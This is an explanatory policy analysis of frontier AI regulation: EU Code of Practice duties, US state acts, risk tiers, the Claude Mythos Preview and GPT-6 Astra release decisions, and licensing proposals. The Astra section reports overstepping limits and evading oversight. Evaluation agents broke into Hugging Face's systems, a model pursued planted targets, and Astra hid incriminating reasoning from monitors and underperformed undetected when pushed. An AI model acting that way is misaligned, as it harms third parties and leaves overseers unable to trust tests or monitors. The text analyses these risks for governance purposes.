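The AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail. Markus Anderljung, the first-named writer of the 2023 frontier proposal, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that prepared the Code.

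As in the American states, a company that follows the chapter starts with a framework, but it must keep that framework at least "state of the art". The framework defines tiers of risk and the safeguards for each, and estimates when the company's models will reach a higher tier than any they have reached so far. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days.

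The company then identifies the risks its model could pose. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, considering examples such as discrimination, privacy and public mental health. This is broader than the American definition, but not every biased output counts as a systemic risk, because the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely.

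Next, testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's dangerous abilities as people who might misuse it would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed through the process, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this requirement as an answer to long-standing concerns about companies evaluating their own models.

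The results go into a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see the model's behavior as well as its scores. Companies generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. An American transparency report can be a few summary paragraphs, so a regulator in Brussels should learn far more about a model than one in Sacramento. The European public may learn less, since companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

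The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The chatbot death would therefore be reportable in the EU if the provider's model was involved, and the hiring tool's discrimination most likely would be too. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

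The state acts require a company only to describe its cybersecurity practices and follow them. The chapter sets a minimum standard, which includes protecting models against a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

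Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, 2025, *General FAQ*). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories have no systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security chapter has had little practical effect on them so far.

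### The White House Accord

The nearest federal equivalent to the state acts is the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that sets out four layers of control over frontier AI. It has no enforcement mechanism, so no agency can fine a company for breaking it.

State law could still give some of the Accord's promises legal force. If a large developer wrote an Accord commitment into its published framework, California could fine it for failing to keep that commitment. The state acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while knowingly ignoring it might break that rule. The legal risk would be much lower for a company that signed the Accord and then said nothing about it.

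### Compliance so far

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers have complied since California's law took effect. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and released a report with its latest model, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents, and the attorney general the first summary of whistleblower reports. New York's first report follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

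The EU record is also short. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AI Frontiers' assessment of the code provides a baseline for comparison. At the time, several companies had yet to release any safety framework, and many of the model cards others published left out safety evaluations entirely.

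### Who writes the standards

Critics object that developers largely write the standards they must follow. Under the American state laws, a company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its own safeguards, and its own criteria for when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

The penalties can also encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to have outside specialists test every model for help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips one test, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing." Illinois's audits only partly reduce this problem, because the act requires the auditor to check whether the company followed its framework and the act's other disclosure rules, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

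The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) gives the usual reply that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes this fast. A test written into a statute could be obsolete before the statute took effect, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks. Publication also puts some pressure on companies, because rivals, researchers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

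The reply is persuasive about testing methods but less so about how much danger to the public is acceptable, since a legislature could settle that in general terms and leave companies to work out how to measure it. The EU has moved partway toward this by requiring companies to justify their risk tiers to a regulator that sees the full evidence, but the company still drafts the tiers first and the regulator responds.

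## When assessed risk limits a model's release

A safety framework matters most when it stops a release or puts conditions on one. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a common scale that matched each of four levels of assessed risk with restrictions on whether, to whom or with what safeguards a developer may release a model. The scale remains a proposal, but it fits Anthropic's 2026 release decision on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra fairly well. Both companies made those decisions themselves, but members of Congress have since proposed bills that would give the government a say.

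### Four levels of assessed risk

At the lowest level of risk, a model is extremely unlikely to threaten public safety, even if other people later improve it with more training or new tools. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can answer primary-school and some secondary-school biology questions. Frontier rules would not restrict such a model's release, but they write that restrictions from other forms of AI regulation "could and should continue to apply".

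The rating covers only severe risks to public safety. If a CV-screening tool built on this chatbot ranked women below equally qualified men, the model's low rating would not affect whether anyone had broken discrimination law.

At the second level, testing has found no severe risk, but notable uncertainty remains. An example is a general-purpose assistant that reads and synthesises scientific papers, including biology papers, as well as a person but cannot produce new insights. Fine-tuning it or building it into a larger system might still make it more capable. The developer would therefore avoid giving the model's parameters (weights) to high-risk parties and would watch for signs that such enhancements were making it more dangerous. If monitoring for, say, 12 months produced no clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move down to the lowest level.

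The third level is for models with some severe risks and some safe uses. For example, an assistant might help create new vaccines but, without significant safeguards, also predict which pathogens could escape vaccine immunity. The developer may release such a model with state-of-the-art safeguards, such as checking who its customers are, restricting fine-tuning, banning certain applications and monitoring use closely. It should also rigorously test whether the safeguards work. Anderljung and colleagues say these measures add to the restrictions that other AI regulation imposes. If a hospital wanted to use the vaccine assistant to help diagnose patients, it would have to pass the developer's customer checks, and the rules on medical devices and patient data would still apply.

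At the highest risk level, nobody can reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, so the developer should not release the model. One example is an assistant that can design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture without help. The developer should protect such a model from theft and consider deleting it. Further experiments would require great caution and close consultation with independent safety experts, and might need a regulator's approval.

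A model's level depends on more than its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. They also expected better defences to make individual models less risky over time. Safeguards matter just as much, since the vaccine assistant belongs at the third level only while its safeguards hold. The hardest judgement is therefore how much confidence in the safeguards is enough, and the white paper does not specify a number.

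### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and other companies could use the model for defensive security work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

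Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. It eventually aimed to let users deploy models of this class safely at scale, and planned to introduce new safeguards first in a less risky Claude Opus model, according to the news site MeriTalk. It then widened access in steps, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three access tiers with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work, described on Anthropic's Glasswing page (2026). A later model, Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

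This closely matches the third level, with customer checks and use limited to beneficial applications. The benefit of restricting access will probably shrink with time. Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful cyber abilities to arrive soon, and once attackers have them, holding back Mythos will protect nobody. Until then, defenders get a head start in finding and fixing flaws.

### GPT-6 Astra

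OpenAI's decision shows more clearly how a written threshold leads to safeguards. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

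On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a model still in development. That uncertainty was enough to require OpenAI to slow development under the framework until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

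OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical after further testing, the first time an OpenAI model had received that rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a single file.

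Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the general public. It had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which in the terms of the 2023 scale puts Astra at the third level and not the fourth. The conditions of release were these:

- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
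- Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.
- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

The monitors address a danger that customer checks cannot. In July, with no malicious user involved, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later planted tempting targets in a simulated version of that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

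It is harder to judge how far the safeguards justify OpenAI's confidence. In OpenAI's tests of prompts worded to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The true risk should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for misuse. But refusals alone would be a weak basis for releasing a Critical model.

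OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also disclosed that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, any risk rating depends on tests that show what a model can really do. Astra already has the highest cyber rating, so hidden underperformance is unlikely to have lowered it, but it could make a model look safer than it is in another area, such as biology.

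The safeguards can also affect people outside cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. For example, a firm using Astra to screen thousands of CVs overnight might find that the task had halted. The firm would have to deal with this frontier safeguard as well as the rules on hiring.

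Anthropic withheld its whole model from the public, while OpenAI released a model with similar abilities but withheld its most dangerous functions. Anthropic's approach relies less on refusals and classifiers, but it also prevents the public from using the model for harmless purposes.

### Who can stop a release

If OpenAI had released Astra without the safeguards its framework requires, California could have sued it. The state acts mostly hold a developer to its own framework, and none of them requires approval before release. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

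Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, under Article 93 of the AI Act, to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls this a "request", but a provider that refuses risks a heavy fine. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

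A provider that has sent the Commission its report on a new model need not wait for an answer before putting the model on the market, so if the Commission intervenes, it will usually do so after people have started to use the model. The Commission also has no authority over a model's release outside the EU.

The US government has already forced models offline without a frontier AI statute. In June 2026, it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It used export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and customers were without two models from 12 June to 1 July. Anderljung and colleagues had warned against relying on a frontier model for work in which its sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. A hospital that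 depended on either model for urgent decisions would have faced that danger.

President Trump favours voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's current approach is, in effect, approval before release. If they are right, developers already need a form of permission, but no statute sets the test for granting it or a time limit for the decision.

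### Proposals for federal approval

Several proposals in Congress would put such powers into law. They differ in who tests a model and in who can stop it.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What can stop it | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
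| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | No release before a review of 30 to 60 days | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Not introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing before release | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported, is the clearest case of licensing. A model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so a slow regulator would delay safe models. If the regulator only has the power to block a release, models go on sale unless it intervenes, and a slow regulator lets dangerous models reach the market. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a House bill for National Security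 Agency reviews that limits the delay by giving the agency 30 days and a single 30-day extension.

The SAFE AI Act combines several of these powers. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, the models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three main bills (the third is the FRONTIER Act), but they criticise its timing. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill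 in March 2027, most of it would begin in September 2028. By comparison, only five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Astra.

Anthropic's draft would make a government veto much rarer. A judge could suspend a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale the state acts call catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Astra's rating would probably not have met this test, because it measures what the model can do, not whether an attack is imminent. The draft would also bar every other department and official from suspending a model, a rule that might have prevented the June suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive,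 Dario Amodei, published a broader outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies after something has gone wrong. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, while the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

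Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would bar companies from releasing high-risk systems until federal officials had approved them. It would also require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a large business that sells only a CV-screening tool would need a charter.

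None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control Congress from January and may win some Republican support. But according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the proposals will probably be hard to pass, partly because Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry.

### The case for and against licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that competition discourages caution. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff says that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. OpenAI had a conflict of interest with Astra because it wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough, while standing to profit from the release. It did give its own model the worst rating and delay it,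 which counts in its favour. A licensing law would matter more for a company less willing to do either.

Another argument for acting before release is that a cyberattack can spread within hours, so an order that arrives a month after release may come too late. Regulators in many countries approve new medicines before sale for a similar reason.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), however, that an approval requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would test the models. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach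 over the MONITOR Act's.

The tests are another weakness. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that evaluations still needed to become more standardised, more objective and better at revealing dangerous capabilities, and warned that a shallow audit can give false assurance. A mistaken government approval could do more harm than a mistaken company statement, because it would probably reassure the public more. Astra can underperform unnoticed when pushed to do so, which suggests that the problem remains.

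A licensing law also has to say which models need a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing in 2025 for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could have approved a change to that definition. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, so Anthropic would not have had to submit them for testing.

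Delay can also reduce safety, because defenders have to wait for better tools too. In Astra's case the loss might have been small. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first saying it could not rule out a Critical rating, so a 30-day government review starting that day would have ended three days after the actual release. A review that could start only once the model was finished would have delayed it longer.

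Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023, including OpenAI, before published safety frameworks became the more common approach, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for licensing, at least for models that reach a threshold like OpenAI's Critical. There are few such models, and their developers already run long tests before release. The case for licensing every model above a compute threshold is weaker, since many would pose no severe risk and would take up testers' time.

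### When the weights are public

Most of these restrictions depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a suspicious account, make the model refuse more requests, or withdraw the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a light risk assessment about every three months and to be able to withdraw a model quickly if its risk had grown.

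A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights and run them on a computer the developer cannot monitor. The classifiers and monitors that OpenAI put around Astra run on its own systems, so they would not come with the weights. The model's refusals would still be there, because training builds them into the weights, but users can remove them with a modest amount of further training.

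A government order would not help much either. The Commission could require a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, and the main download sites might remove it, but copies would remain on private computers and on servers outside the EU. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit.

The second level of the 2023 scale is much stricter for open-weight models than it first appears. It allows release with a monitoring period, assuming the developer can add restrictions if monitoring reveals a severe risk. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do anything about a risk that monitoring reveals. Publishing the weights also makes them available to high-risk parties, who should not have them at this level. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised developers not to release a model's weights openly until doing so appeared sufficiently safe.

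Requiring approval before release is easiest to justify for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. Approval achieves less when an equally capable model is already public, since blocking a second one barely changes what an attacker can do. An agency with few testers should concentrate on the first open-weight release at each new level of capability.

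## Rules for general-purpose models below the frontier

Most general-purpose models fall below the frontier tier, but their developers often have legal duties regardless of how customers use the models. In the EU, these duties cover documentation, copyright and training data. The United States has no national equivalent. California comes closest with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its frontier law, SB 53, also puts a few light duties on frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. None of these rules requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, which matters most for capable models just outside the frontier tier.

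### The EU's 10^23 line

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says a model with about one billion parameters and a large training data set typically uses that much. This threshold is a hundredth of the EU's frontier threshold and a thousandth of the American one. The cluster of 50,000 chips in the earlier worked example would cross it in 83 minutes, and the company with 2,000 chips in about 35 hours. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

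The compute threshold is only an indication. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not count as general-purpose, however much compute it took to train, because it cannot do a broad range of tasks. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it does many different tasks well. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

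The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Who receives the result | Applies to exempt open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and energy use | AI Office, on request | No |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | No |
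| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody by default | Yes |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | AI Office can contact the representative | No |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for many high-risk systems but kept the timetable for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So the developer of the language model inside a CV-screening tool already has duties, while the firm selling the tool has until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules.

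### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the documentation and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice. The documentation chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), includes a standard form for describing a model. Signatories keep each version of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. They also publish a contact address and normally have 14 days to supply any further information that a company building on the model needs.

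This could be the CV-screening firm's only way to learn what the developer knows about the model's weaknesses, for example in reading Polish job titles. A national regulator checking the CV tool can also get information about the underlying model through the AI Office. The public sees much less, because the chapter only encourages signatories to publish their documentation.

EU copyright law generally lets a company mine data from works it can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right. Signatories to the code of practice's Copyright chapter commit to respecting such reservations (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*). According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, web crawlers, the programs that collect training text, must not bypass effective technical protections,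 such as paywalls. They must skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial pirates. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone.

An illustrator whose drawings appear on somebody else's website cannot edit that site's robots.txt. The GPAI Code's copyright chapter recognises other machine-readable signals, which may help if the illustrator can attach one to the image. Signatories must also try to stop their models from reproducing protected training material and must accept complaints from rights holders, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*.

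xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, must show by other means that it complies on documentation and copyright. The training-content summary is less flexible, because all providers must use a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes.

### Changing somebody else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 4 × 10^25, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A firm that exceeds the limit usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on all the frontier duties, including notifying the Commission.

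A firm that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took must use a fallback limit of a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model or a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk one. Suppose a firm spends 10^23 operations fine-tuning an ordinary model. If it knows that the original took 5 × 10^24, it is well under the limit of about 1.7 × 10^24. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the firm cannot estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the firm becomes a provider.

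The rule spares thousands of small companies, but compute predicts the danger of a modification even less well than that of a whole model. Removing a model's refusals, for instance, takes far less than a third of the original compute.

### The open-weight exemption

A model qualifies for the EU exemption only if its developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and usage, and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The licence cannot ban commercial use or cap the number of users, but it can require credit to the developer and include proportionate safeguards against dangerous uses.

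Making money from the model can also end the exemption. Under the guidelines, monetisation includes charging for essential support or security updates, charging fees or running advertising on a hosted version, and, in most cases, processing users' personal data. Providers may still sell optional premium services. An open-weight company that also sells access through its own servers may find it hard to tell whether it still qualifies.

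The exemption spares the developer from writing documentation that outsiders can partly reconstruct from the published model. Outsiders cannot work out the training data from the weights, which is a good reason to keep the copyright policy and the training summary mandatory. A systemic-risk model never qualifies for the exemption, whatever its licence.

### California's lighter rules

AB 2013 has no threshold for compute or revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers generative AI that the public in California can use, free or paid, if the developer has released or substantially modified it since the start of 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data that covers twelve items, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic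 data. The law exempts systems built solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

AB 2013 covers more downstream developers than the EU's rules do. It counts anyone who substantially modifies a generative system for public use as a developer, and fine-tuning can be enough. If the CV-screening firm retrained a language model on its customers' past hiring decisions, the EU would almost certainly not treat it as the model's provider. California might require the firm to disclose that it trained the product on applicants' personal information, assuming that the product generates text and that selling it to employers counts as making it available to the public.

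The summaries are too general to settle most individual complaints. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on a particular drawing. The summary may name a data source and the collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The law also has no enforcement clause of its own, so a plaintiff would have to sue under the state's unfair competition law, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries.

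xAI sued to block the law, partly on free-speech grounds. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it, reasoning that the summaries help customers choose between competing models, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) recounts. The ruling decided only that xAI was unlikely to win. At a hearing in November, appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, reported Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, but they had published no decision by 28 November. A federal proposal to displace the law is a separate threat to it.

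SB 53 applies to far fewer companies. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must provide only the short transparency report and incident reports, and the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The whistleblower rules matter more for such a company, because an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

### Distilled models

Distillation can keep a capable model well below the compute thresholds. Suppose a company has its best model generate 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at 2 × 10^12 operations each, then trains a small model on them. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^23 operations, and the training takes another 4 × 10^23. The EU's guidelines count both towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, but the total of 8 × 10^23 is only 8% of that threshold.

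When a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, the compute used to train the stronger model does not appear to count toward the threshold. A developer who downloads a public collection of those answers need not count the compute that produced them either. The stronger model's training compute would probably count if the developer had started from its parameters, for instance by deleting some and retraining the rest, because the guidelines include the compute used to train a pre-trained starting point. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

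In the EU, the developer of a distilled model therefore usually has only the ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic-risk model. The American frontier acts mostly don't cover distilled models, since New York dropped the distillation clause from its original bill. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California only encourages a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving its smaller foundation models. If the public can use a distilled model, AB 2013 requires its developer to say whether it used synthetic data, but not how capable the model is.

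### Open-weight models from abroad

A foreign open-weight model some months behind the best may fall between the European and American compute thresholds. If it was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have the EU's frontier duties but none under the state acts. If it was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and has a qualifying free licence, the EU normally requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. In both cases, AB 2013 requires a training data summary if Californians can use the model.

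The EU's rules apply to developers based elsewhere if they offer a model for download to people in the EU, because this counts as placing it on the market. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the model's provider. A CV-screening firm in Lyon could therefore take on duties for a model it did not train, including a summary of training data it had never seen, which it would struggle to write. Checking the licence before downloading could help it avoid these duties.

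Regulators would have difficulty enforcing any of this against a company with no office or revenue in the EU or California. They have more influence over local firms that host the company's model or build products on it, but those firms know much less about how the developer made it.

### Biological design tools

A model that designs proteins or DNA sequences can be dangerous even if it cannot hold a conversation. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such tools out of their 2023 proposal and wanted targeted rules for them. These tools are also unlikely to count as foundation models under the state acts, and their narrow range keeps them out of the EU's general-purpose category even if their training used more than 10^23 operations. The Commission cannot designate them as systemic-risk models, because that power covers only general-purpose models.

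AB 2013 may apply. Its definition of generative AI covers systems that generate synthetic content, "such as" text and images, that imitates their training data, and a newly designed protein sequence arguably fits. If so, a developer offering the tool to the public would have to describe its data sources, which could show biosecurity researchers whether the tool was trained on viruses that infect people. The developer would still not have to test the tool or restrict access to it.

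Screening of DNA orders is the closest thing to a targeted rule, and it applies to suppliers and customers, not to the tool. A designed sequence cannot do harm until somebody makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. In 2024, the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A condition on federal funding does not bind privately funded laboratories, and anyone with a DNA synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it.

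Screening works whichever tool produced the sequence, including one the user downloaded years ago. But much screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and a design tool could produce a protein that does the same damage with an unfamiliar sequence. Screening would work better if developers of the most capable biological tools also had to test them and help suppliers recognise their designs. None of the laws described so far requires that.

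### How light these rules should be

The strongest reason for keeping rules below the frontier light is that compliance costs do not shrink as models get smaller. On chips running at 40% of a peak 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^23 operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or roughly $140,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A $50,000 legal bill would add more than a third to that cost but would be trivial for a company spending $100 million on a run. Heavy rules could therefore leave the market to the companies that the frontier acts were meant to regulate. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

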